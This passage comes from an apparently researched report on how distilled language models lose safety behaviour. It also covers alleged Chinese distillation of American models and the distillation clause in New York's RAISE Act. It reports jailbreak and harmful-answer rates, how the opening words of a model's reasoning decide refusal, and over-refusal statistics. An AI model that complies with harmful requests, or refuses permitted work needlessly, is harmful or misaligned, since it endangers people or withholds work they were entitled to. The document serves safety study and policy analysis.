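| Qwen 7B | 2.0 → 2.0 | 32.6 → 15.7 | 9.9 → 12.1 | 95.7 → 48.6 |
| Llama 8B | 0.0 → 1.0 | 8.1 → 19.7 | 17.0 → 2.2 | 97.4 → 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 27.4 → 22.4 | 42.7 → 1.7 | 96.8 → 70.6 |
| Average | 4.5 → 10.5 | 20.0 → 20.3 | 27.9 → 5.1 | 96.6 → 49.7 |

Nearly all of the rise in stereotyping comes from the smallest student model, so it is weak evidence about distillation in general. When the system prompt told the models to hate a particular group, the Llama student agreed with 22 per cent of the stereotypes, compared with 79 per cent for the instruct model.

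Toxicity hardly changed on average because large increases and decreases offset each other. The Llama student did worst when the system prompt encouraged offensive language, scoring 50.1 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for Meta's instruct model. Meta's chat training had apparently taught the instruct model to resist such prompts. The student started from the base model, so it never had that training.

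The privacy results look better for distillation, but models that leak less do not always refuse more. When the prompt included examples of disclosure, the smallest student leaked private details in 40 per cent of cases and refused in only 7 per cent. In more than half of cases it did neither, though some of those answers may have been failed attempts to repeat the details. Without examples in the prompt, the students leaked almost as often as the matching instruct models (81 per cent against 85 per cent).

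The students did much worse on harmful requests. Kini and colleagues report that the share handled safely fell from 80 per cent for instruct models to 20 per cent for distilled ones, though they do not break this figure down by model as they do the others. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three R1 students on three collections of harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak). The students gave harmful answers to between 50 and 82 per cent of the requests.

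The two studies found very different rates of needless refusal. Kini and colleagues found that the students refused 32 per cent of ordinary moral questions, compared with 0.5 per cent for the instruct models. But Lee and colleagues found that the students refused at most 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive caution. The moral questions required the exact answer "wrong" or "not wrong", so some of the supposed refusals may have been answers in the wrong format.

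Not every distilled model has this weakness. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also had no reinforcement learning of its own and learned from the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, partly through on-policy distillation. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it gave harmful answers to 4.5 per cent of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 54.0 per cent for the Llama student of R1. The two students had different base models, data and training methods, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers 38.4 per cent of the time.

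### Why refusals may fail to pass

One possible reason is that the R1 students saw few refusals in training, in which case adding some should help. STAR-1, a method that Lee and colleagues tested, trains a student on 1,000 selected examples of reasoning about safety policies. It cut the average rate of harmful answers across the three tests from 52.0 to 14.1 per cent for the Llama student, but only from 57.9 to 49.9 per cent for the 7B Qwen student. A shortage of examples could explain much of the Llama student's behaviour, but the Qwen student evidently needed more examples or a different kind.

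Another explanation is that further training erodes refusals the student already had. This cannot explain much in the 7B and 8B students, whose base models had little chat training to lose, but it does happen in other models. Kini and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 instruct models fine-tuned on demonstrations of reasoning. After being shown examples of refusal, the original 7B model leaked personal details in 9.9 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned one in 84.7 per cent.

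Even training on text chosen for its safety can make a model give more harmful answers. SafeChain, another method in Lee and colleagues' comparison, trains a student on R1's reasoning and answers after a filter has removed unsafe ones. When the researchers applied it to Qwen3-8B, harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 4.5 to 39.0 per cent. The increase was much smaller on HarmBench (35.1 to 41.2 per cent), and the rate fell slightly on WildJailbreak. A developer who checked only that the training examples were safe would have missed the large increase on StrongREJECT.

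A third suggestion is that students copy the form of a teacher's reasoning without its function. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects refusals. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated up to five passages of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled up to five answers from each passage. Answers that followed the same passage agreed with one another much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning does influence whether a model refuses.

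In the Llama student of R1, though, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the student complied or refused. The researchers looked at prompts that the student sometimes answered and sometimes refused. For a request about identity theft, they supplied the first sentence and let the student continue 15 times. The student nearly always complied when the sentence began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but always refused when it was instead phrased as "someone is asking me" how to do so.

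The same openings had similar effects in the 7B Qwen student. Both students may have learned from R1 which openings lead to refusals, which would mean that part of the teacher's behaviour did carry over. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, tended to settle on an outcome more gradually. These findings come from 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended on the reasoning, so they do not show how often the first sentence determines the outcome in ordinary use.

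Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that "form without function" is too strong a description. They trained R1 students on refusals with and without the reasoning that led to them. Removing the reasoning worsened the Llama student's safety score, the average of its rates of harmful answers and needless refusals, from 19.1 to 33.7 per cent. Learning the reasoning therefore helped these students behave more safely, though the smallest Qwen3 model showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

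The student's earlier training also matters. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave teachers harmful requests together with written safety policies, then trained students on the teachers' reasoning and answers without the policies. The students learned the teachers' style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. For each answer, Pathmanathan and Huang calculated the average KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and those of its base model. Unsafe answers had a lower divergence than safe ones, and the student's internal activations were also closer to the base model's. They conclude that the unsafe answers come from the base model. The pattern fits that conclusion but does not prove it, since one would expect safety training to change refusals more than other answers anyway.

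The measure is still useful for choosing between answers. When the researchers generated eight answers to each request and kept the one whose activations least resembled the base model's, successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 per cent on average, depending on the test. Choosing at random had almost no effect. The method also reduced the student models' performance by 7.6 per cent in school mathematics and 11.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge.

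### Why a larger teacher may not help

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models with seven teachers. Most of the teachers were students of R1, so the new models were two steps removed from it. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some teachers worked poorly even with a student from the same base model. The gap between teacher and student remained after reinforcement learning.

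The teacher's size did affect general ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost between 48 and 57 per cent of its performance when it was trained on outputs from the 1.5B model distilled from R1. A developer who chose a small teacher because it happened to produce safer students could therefore end up with less capable ones.

Lee and colleagues found no steady benefit from size either. For the 1.5B student of R1, they compared safety data written by larger models from the same family with data the student wrote itself. The student's own data gave the best ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain. Because that ratio does not rank the students by safety alone, Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison is more direct evidence.

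### Carrying safety across on purpose

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the student's own answers. Let $p$ be the student's probabilities over complete answers to a prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the share of those answers that a safety filter accepts. Let $p^+$ be the student's own answers after filtering. For any other source of accepted answers $r$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

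The first term is the least the student must change to give only accepted answers. If the filter accepts a quarter of the student's answers, this term is $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39. The second term is the extra change from imitating another source, and it is zero only when the training answers follow the student's own distribution. A smaller change should disturb fewer of the student's other abilities, but it does not guarantee a safer or more capable student.

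A student that rarely refuses will write few refusals to learn from, so in ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues add an instruction telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They filter the resulting answers and train the student on those that pass, without the instruction. This changes the distribution of accepted answers somewhat, so the second term is no longer exactly zero on harmful prompts.

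The table compares this approach with others on two R1 students. "Harmful" is the average over the three collections of harmful requests, and "needless" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused. DirectRefusal trains the student to refuse after a fixed thought instead of real reasoning. SafeKey adds a second training signal to STAR-1's data.

| Method | Qwen 7B: harmful (%) | Qwen 7B: needless (%) | Llama 8B: harmful (%) | Llama 8B: needless (%) | Llama 8B: reasoning score (%) |
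|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 1.2 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 45.4 | 43.6 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 50.5 | 0.4 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 49.9 | 2.4 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| SafeKey | 41.7 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 8.0 | 62.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 39.2 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

The Llama student trained with DirectRefusal refused half of the harmless prompts, which would make it a poor product. STAR-1 made the same student much safer, but the student then refused about one in eight harmless prompts. ThinkSafe caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts and preserved the student's reasoning, but the Llama student still answered a quarter of harmful requests. ThinkSafe's results may also be slightly overstated, because the same classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, filtered its training data and judged the answers for harm.

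ThinkSafe assumes that the student can recognise harm when told to look for it. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without safety training may not be able to do this. Their results are encouraging, since the method worked on students that DeepSeek had made from base models. Those students may have learned what counts as harmful from pre-training or from R1's text.

On-policy distillation can also strengthen refusals. Li, An and colleagues (2026) found this with ordinary chat models in *SafeSteer*. They made a teacher by copying the student and adding a refusal vector to the copy's activations. This teacher refuses everything, even harmless prompts. To limit the damage, they trained the student on only 100 harmful prompts, using the teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens associated with refusal.

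The method reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent, while the model's average score on five general tests rose from 68.9 to 69.2 per cent. The gains were smaller for two Llama models. All the models already refused most harmful requests, so the study shows that distillation can reinforce existing safeguards but is weaker evidence on whether it can restore them in a student model that has few. The general tests would reveal widespread refusals of harmless requests but were not designed to catch occasional ones.

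### Distilling a model after unlearning

Some safeguards aim to remove a dangerous capability instead of teaching a model to refuse. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing the capability, but often leaves enough of it in the weights that a little further training can bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a student with random starting weights on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The student acquired the teacher's remaining abilities, and the unwanted one was much harder to restore.

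Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried starting from a copy of the teacher whose weights they had partly scrambled with noise. More noise made the removal more durable but required more training to recover the useful abilities. Both versions work because the student starts with little or none of the unwanted capability. The R1 students began as fully pre-trained Llama and Qwen models, so distilling from a teacher that had unlearned something would not have removed that knowledge from them.

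## The dispute over copying frontier models through their public interfaces

DeepSeek owned R1, so it needed nobody's permission to train other models on R1's answers. During 2026, American developers and the US government accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. They say the companies broke the rules of access, a claim about duties, and that the resulting models have the American models' abilities without their safeguards, a claim about traits. The public evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

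### The allegations

OpenAI told the US House select committee on China in a letter of 12 February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, according to extracts in The News. Eleven days later, Anthropic complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

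The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
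| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |
| MiniMax | – | no figure |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned Claude's written reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Zhipu had Claude grade answers and clean training data. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. If so, the two companies may have broken privacy duties to those customers, whether or not distillation is legal.

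The US government has gone further than the companies on some points. In July Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic names its Opus models but not Fable. The one attempt to distill Fable that the account describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

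The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation of September 2026 in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

At least one claim in the advisory cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, months before either model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not released until September of that year. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but the dates would still be wrong. The campaigns may still have happened, but the error is a reason to want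 the underlying evidence before relying on the advisory's account of which models were trained on which.

### The replies

The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation, and DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. DeepSeek's closest thing to a reply is its earlier statement that it did not deliberately include OpenAI-written answers in V3's training data.

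China's commerce ministry said the American charge of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Both points could be true even if all of Anthropic's account records are accurate. SenseTime was among the companies that Anthropic accused less than three months later.

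### The claim that safeguards are lost

In February, Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, and in September it said more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer". In an April memorandum quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios made a different accusation, that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols". A student model that never learned to refuse may behave like one whose developer removed its refusals, but only the second involves a decision to remove a protection.

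The September report adds one finding. Anthropic says its research shows that distilling a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because a student that learns to reason from coding problems can use the same skill elsewhere. But Anthropic has not published the size of the gain. It also has not published how often its own distilled students refused harmful requests, which it would need to support its safety claim.

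Independent tests show weak safeguards in some of the named companies' models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Under a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), the updated R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 per cent. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs also answered many harmful requests in outside tests.

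Neither result shows that copying an American model was the cause. R1's poor score partly reflects how well DeepSeek's own safety training worked, and the small student models had no documented safety training. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave far fewer harmful answers on one of the same tests, which shows that a distilled model can still refuse harmful requests. Qwen3-8B came out before the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, so it is not evidence about them.

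A researcher could separate the effects of copying from those of the developer's own choices by training four student models from one base model. Two would learn from a frontier model's answers and two from the same number of answers from another source. One student in each pair would then get standard safety training. The table gives invented rates of harmful answers.

| | Frontier model's answers (%) | Other answers (%) |
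|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 60 | 58 |
| Standard safety training | 12 | 10 |

With these numbers, copying adds 2 percentage points and leaving out safety training adds 48, so the developer's choice would explain nearly all of the harm. If the student of the frontier model stayed at 50 per cent after safety training, that would mean copying makes the training less effective, and the complaint would be much stronger. The researcher should also measure capability, since a model that answers every harmful request badly is less dangerous than one that answers half of them well. Anthropic could run this comparison with Claude and an open-weight base model, without help from the companies it accuses.

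A teacher model's safeguards can still affect the student by limiting what can be copied. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found that Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. In this account, Fable's safeguards did not pass to the student, but they limited how much dangerous capability Zhipu could copy from Fable. Zhipu could still try to copy it from other models.

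### What account records can prove

Anthropic's case rests mainly on records of who used Claude. For the February campaigns, it compared internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and in some cases other companies confirmed what it saw. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that metadata in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

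Records like these can identify who requested the outputs, but they are weaker evidence of how that person used them, because a company might also send a competitor's model many prompts to compare it with its own. The content of the requests can sometimes provide stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would be much more direct evidence of training than a large number of exchanges.

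Anthropic reports "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate, and outsiders cannot calculate one without the records. For now, they have to rely on the word of a company that competes with those it accuses. A court or regulator could ask an independent examiner to test the method on accounts whose owners are already known, including those of ordinary heavy users, and count how often it identifies the wrong owner.

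### What the student's own behaviour can prove

People often notice a possible case of distillation when a model gives another model's name. This is weak evidence on its own. Web pages contain many chatbot answers that begin with the chatbot's name, and a student can pick up the habit from them, as DeepSeek's account of its training data implies. What matters is how much more often a distilled model makes the mistake than one that has merely read the web:

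$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong name}\mid\text{distilled})}{\Pr(\text{wrong name}\mid\text{not distilled})}$$

If the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio would be 1.5, and one wrong name should barely change anyone's mind. Nobody has established the real values for the models in this dispute. A correct name is equally weak evidence, because a developer can easily search the training data for the teacher's name and delete it.

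Stylistic fingerprinting uses more of the text. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Bitton, Bitton and Nisan trained three classifiers to tell apart text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and accepted a classification only when all three agreed. On test texts from those four families, the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent. Copyleaks, a company that sells text-detection software, then reported that this method assigned 74.2 per cent of R1's texts to OpenAI.

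The 0.04 per cent figure describes errors among four families the classifiers had trained on. R1 belongs to none of them, so the figure is not the chance that an accusation against DeepSeek is wrong. Two models can also write alike because they learned from the same web pages or public dataset. To estimate the error rate for accusations of distillation, researchers would have to run the classifiers on many models with known training histories, some distilled from OpenAI's models and some not.

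If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some customers with Claude, anyone who ran either kind of test through those companies' services might have been testing Claude itself. Testers can avoid this by downloading the published weights and running the model themselves.

Watermarks can give a proper error rate, but the teacher's owner must add them in advance. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each position into "green" tokens and the rest, and the teacher slightly favours the green ones. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference. An examiner who has the key counts the green tokens $G$ among $T$ tokens that the student writes and calculates

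$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of tokens that would be green by chance. Suppose that $\gamma$ is one half and that 5,250 of 10,000 tokens are green. Then $z$ is 5, and a model that had never seen the watermark would score that high about once in 3.5 million tests. With only 400 tokens, the same 52.5 per cent gives a $z$ of 1, which chance alone would produce about one time in six. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so an examiner has to leave out repeated phrases, which would otherwise count many times.

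Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that the trace survives in practice. With access to the student's weights, they could detect training on watermarked instructions with a false-positive probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. A hidden preference like those in the number-list experiments would probably make a worse tracer, because it rarely passes between models built on different base models.

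Even a very strong watermark result proves only that the teacher's text reached the student. It does not show who collected the text or whether that person had accepted the teacher's terms. The student's developer may have taken the text in good faith from a public dataset where someone else had posted it. Account records can show who collected the text and under what terms, but not that it reached the student, so an accuser with both kinds of evidence would have a much better case than an accuser with just one. The countermeasures that Anthropic described in September do not include a watermark.

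### The federal response

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0. The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists votes in the full House and the Senate as pending. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and this is partly why supporters want a new law.

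The bill as introduced regulates "model extraction attacks" and, despite its title, does not define theft. Unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model counts as an attack only if the person responsible also bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broke terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume and timing of the queries, so they would not need a watermark or other proof that the finished model was trained on the closed model's outputs.

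Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would have to identify foreign attackers and the businesses that supply them with accounts. The attackers' names would go on a public list. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The bill as introduced limits that vote to attacks after the first assessment, so the 2026 campaigns alone would not trigger a vote. The President could also freeze the property of any identified attacker, including for past attacks, but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion as leverage, because the government can offer not to sanction a company that stops.

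The executive branch has so far relied on warnings and advice. In his April memorandum, Kratsios promised to share information with US companies, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against foreign actors. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had added no company to the Entity List over distillation as of October. Two further bipartisan bills would help companies defend themselves. One would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The other would let developers share more information about threats (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

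None of these measures places a safety duty on the student's developer. As introduced, H.R. 8283 would not require anyone to test a student, train it to refuse, or report an accident. It would treat a company that distilled Claude without permission as an attacker even if the company then added excellent safeguards, but not a company that had permission and released a student with no safeguards. The bill protects the teacher's owner and, through that owner, the American lead in AI. If it slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, it could make people safer indirectly by reducing the number of students, though it would not make those students safer.

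The federal advisory could make some student models worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. If the alterations introduce mistakes, a student model may learn them and pass them on to people who had no part in the copying. Paying customers wrongly flagged as distillers would also receive altered answers. Companies have no duty to follow the agencies' advice.

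### Objections to the campaign against distillation

Anthropic, Kratsios and the sponsors of H.R. 8283 all call distillation itself legitimate, and the bill excludes any training that the model's owner permits. This lets the owner decide what counts as an attack by writing terms of service that forbid training on outputs. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy institute, wants Congress to act but says the bill needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. The bill's definition, as introduced, sets no minimum scale, so it would cover an academic outside the United States who trained a small model on a few hundred answers in violation of the terms.

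How much the Chinese developers gained is also uncertain. The federal agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the developers' strategy. Just Security, which supports sanctions, wrote a few months earlier that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. DeepSeek trained its R1 student models on about 800,000 samples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that number, while the 151 million attributed to Alibaba are nearly 190 times that number. Alibaba's total would be ample for fine-tuning, but only Alibaba could find out how good Qwen would have been without the copied data, by training the model again without it.

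Even if the government punished every company that collected outputs directly, the copied abilities could keep spreading. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can win this contest at all. Just Security cites an analysis in which a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities and others adopt them from published techniques and open weights, which sanctions on named companies cannot easily prevent. The copied abilities can also return to the United States. Two House committees are investigating the use of Chinese models in products for American programmers, and a company that sells such a product may never have sent a prompt to Claude. It could hardly know which earlier models had indirectly supplied the training data, but it could test the model before selling the product.

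The American developers complaining about copying trained their own models largely on text from the open web, mostly without asking or paying the people who wrote it. Several lawsuits over this continue, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The developers' use of other people's work weakens their moral case for controlling what others learn from their models' outputs, but it doesn't affect whether a student model without safeguards is dangerous.

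American companies have also copied one another. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood lists xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese developers of distillation attacks. Elon Musk has since testified that xAI itself distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. H.R. 8283 would not apply to xAI because, as introduced, it covers only foreign attackers.

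## New York's distillation clause and California's compute rule

H.R. 8283 would punish some of the people who copy a model but would not require anyone to test the copy. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, treated some distilled models as "frontier models" in their own right. A large developer who released one would therefore have owed safety duties for the student as well as the teacher. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced this clause with a definition from California, which is based on the amount of computing used in training and does not mention distillation.

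### What the clause covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the text that Hochul first signed, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations at a compute cost above 100 million dollars, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above 5 million dollars. If $10^{26}$ operations cost 100 million dollars, then 5 million dollars would buy $5\times10^{24}$, so the clause could cover a student model trained with about a twentieth of the compute that its teacher needed to qualify.

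The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer, as in sequence distillation.

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over 100 million dollars in total on compute for training frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests, and put safeguards in place against "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model committing serious crimes on its own. The developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable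 risk of such harm, and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties ran up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. The signed text does not require a yearly independent audit, although some law firms' summaries list one.

Under this clause, the student's origin and cost were enough to create the duty, without proof that a trait had passed from teacher to student. The developer then had to test the student itself. This fits the evidence from DeepSeek's R1 students, where the teacher's safety results were a poor guide to how the students behaved.

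The act also placed some duties on the teacher model's developer. Its safety protocol had to describe how it would test whether the model could help someone create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The developer also had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. A large distillation campaign through fraudulent accounts, like those Anthropic alleges, might have qualified.

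### What escaped it

The clause did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, because the teacher had to qualify through its own computing and cost. Suppose a laboratory distilled a frontier model into a smaller one for $20 million, then distilled that into a third model for $6 million. The second model would have been a frontier model under the act, but the third would not, even if it had nearly the same abilities and no safety training.

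The definition also excluded a student as large as its teacher, since it required a larger model to train a smaller one. Laboratories that merge several specialist models into one general student may well use teachers no larger than the student. The act did not specify how to measure size. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, so one model can have more weights than another in total but use fewer per token.

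The requirement of similar capabilities could exclude some dangerous specialized models. For example, a small model that learned only cyberattack skills from a frontier model would be far less capable than the larger model in most respects, so its developer could argue that the clause did not apply.

On-policy distillation is harder to classify. It resembles supervised learning because the teacher's probabilities act as a target for every token, especially when the student matches the full set of probabilities. But the student writes the text, and the version of the method that needs the least compute uses the teacher's score for each token much as reinforcement learning uses a reward. A developer could have argued either way. If the student learned by reinforcement learning from the teacher's grades alone, the developer would have had a much stronger argument that this was not supervised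 learning.

The clause's largest gap was that it missed newcomers who used distillation to avoid the cost of frontier training. A company that had never trained a frontier model could distil one for 6 million dollars and have no duties under the act, because it had not spent 100 million dollars on frontier training. It would have had to train 17 such students to pass that amount. A frontier laboratory distilling its own model would have been covered, but it already had the same duties for the teacher. The clause therefore mostly extended the duties of companies the act already regulated to more of their models.

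The way the act measured cost narrowed the clause further. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the bill as introduced, counted compute "used in training a model". The version Hochul signed counted only the final training run. That excluded failed experiments, and probably also the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data before the student's run begins. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's text during the run, so its compute arguably did count.

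### Whether the clause was ever in force

The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The law firm Alston & Bird gave that date in its guide to the act, and the New York State Bar Association (2026) also expected the act to start in March. The amendment came too late to prevent this. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment passed the Assembly on 11 March but did not reach the governor until 20 March. She signed it a week later.

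One part of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, moves the original act's starting date to 1 January 2027 and took effect as soon as Hochul signed the bill. Another part replaces the old definitions with new ones and takes effect on the same date as the original act. Because Hochul did not sign the bill before 19 March, it postponed an act that had already taken effect under its own terms.

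Going by the wording alone, the distillation clause was law for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has a copy of the old definitions, *§ 1420. Definitions*, marked "Effective March 19, 2026". The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) lists three laws that took effect on 19 March. The RAISE Act is not among them, but the list may be incomplete.

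The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows only the new definitions in the state's code, with a note that they take effect on 1 January 2027. This suggests that the old clause is no longer in force, though one could argue that changing a start date cannot suspend a law already in effect, so the old clause survives until the repeal takes effect. The question would matter only if the attorney general sued a large developer over conduct before January 2027, such as releasing a distilled model without a safety protocol.

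### Counting compute instead

Under the amended act, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations. There is no longer a cost threshold. The count must include the original training run, any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and any other "material modifications" that the developer "applies" to an earlier foundation model. As a sum, the test is

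$$C_{\text{original}} + C_{\text{fine-tuning}} + C_{\text{reinforcement}} + C_{\text{other changes}} > 10^{26}$$

A developer who spends $9\times10^{25}$ operations on pre-training and $2\times10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would qualify alone.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes this definition as taken nearly verbatim from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so the same doubts about what counts arise in both states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

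The wording gives little support for adding the teacher's own training compute to the student's total. Distillation changes only the student, so the teacher is not a model to which the developer "applies" modifications. The word "include" might leave room for other items, but if the teacher's training counted, anyone who fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have made another frontier model. A developer whose web data contained some chatbot answers might have made one too. A court would probably want much clearer wording before reaching that result.

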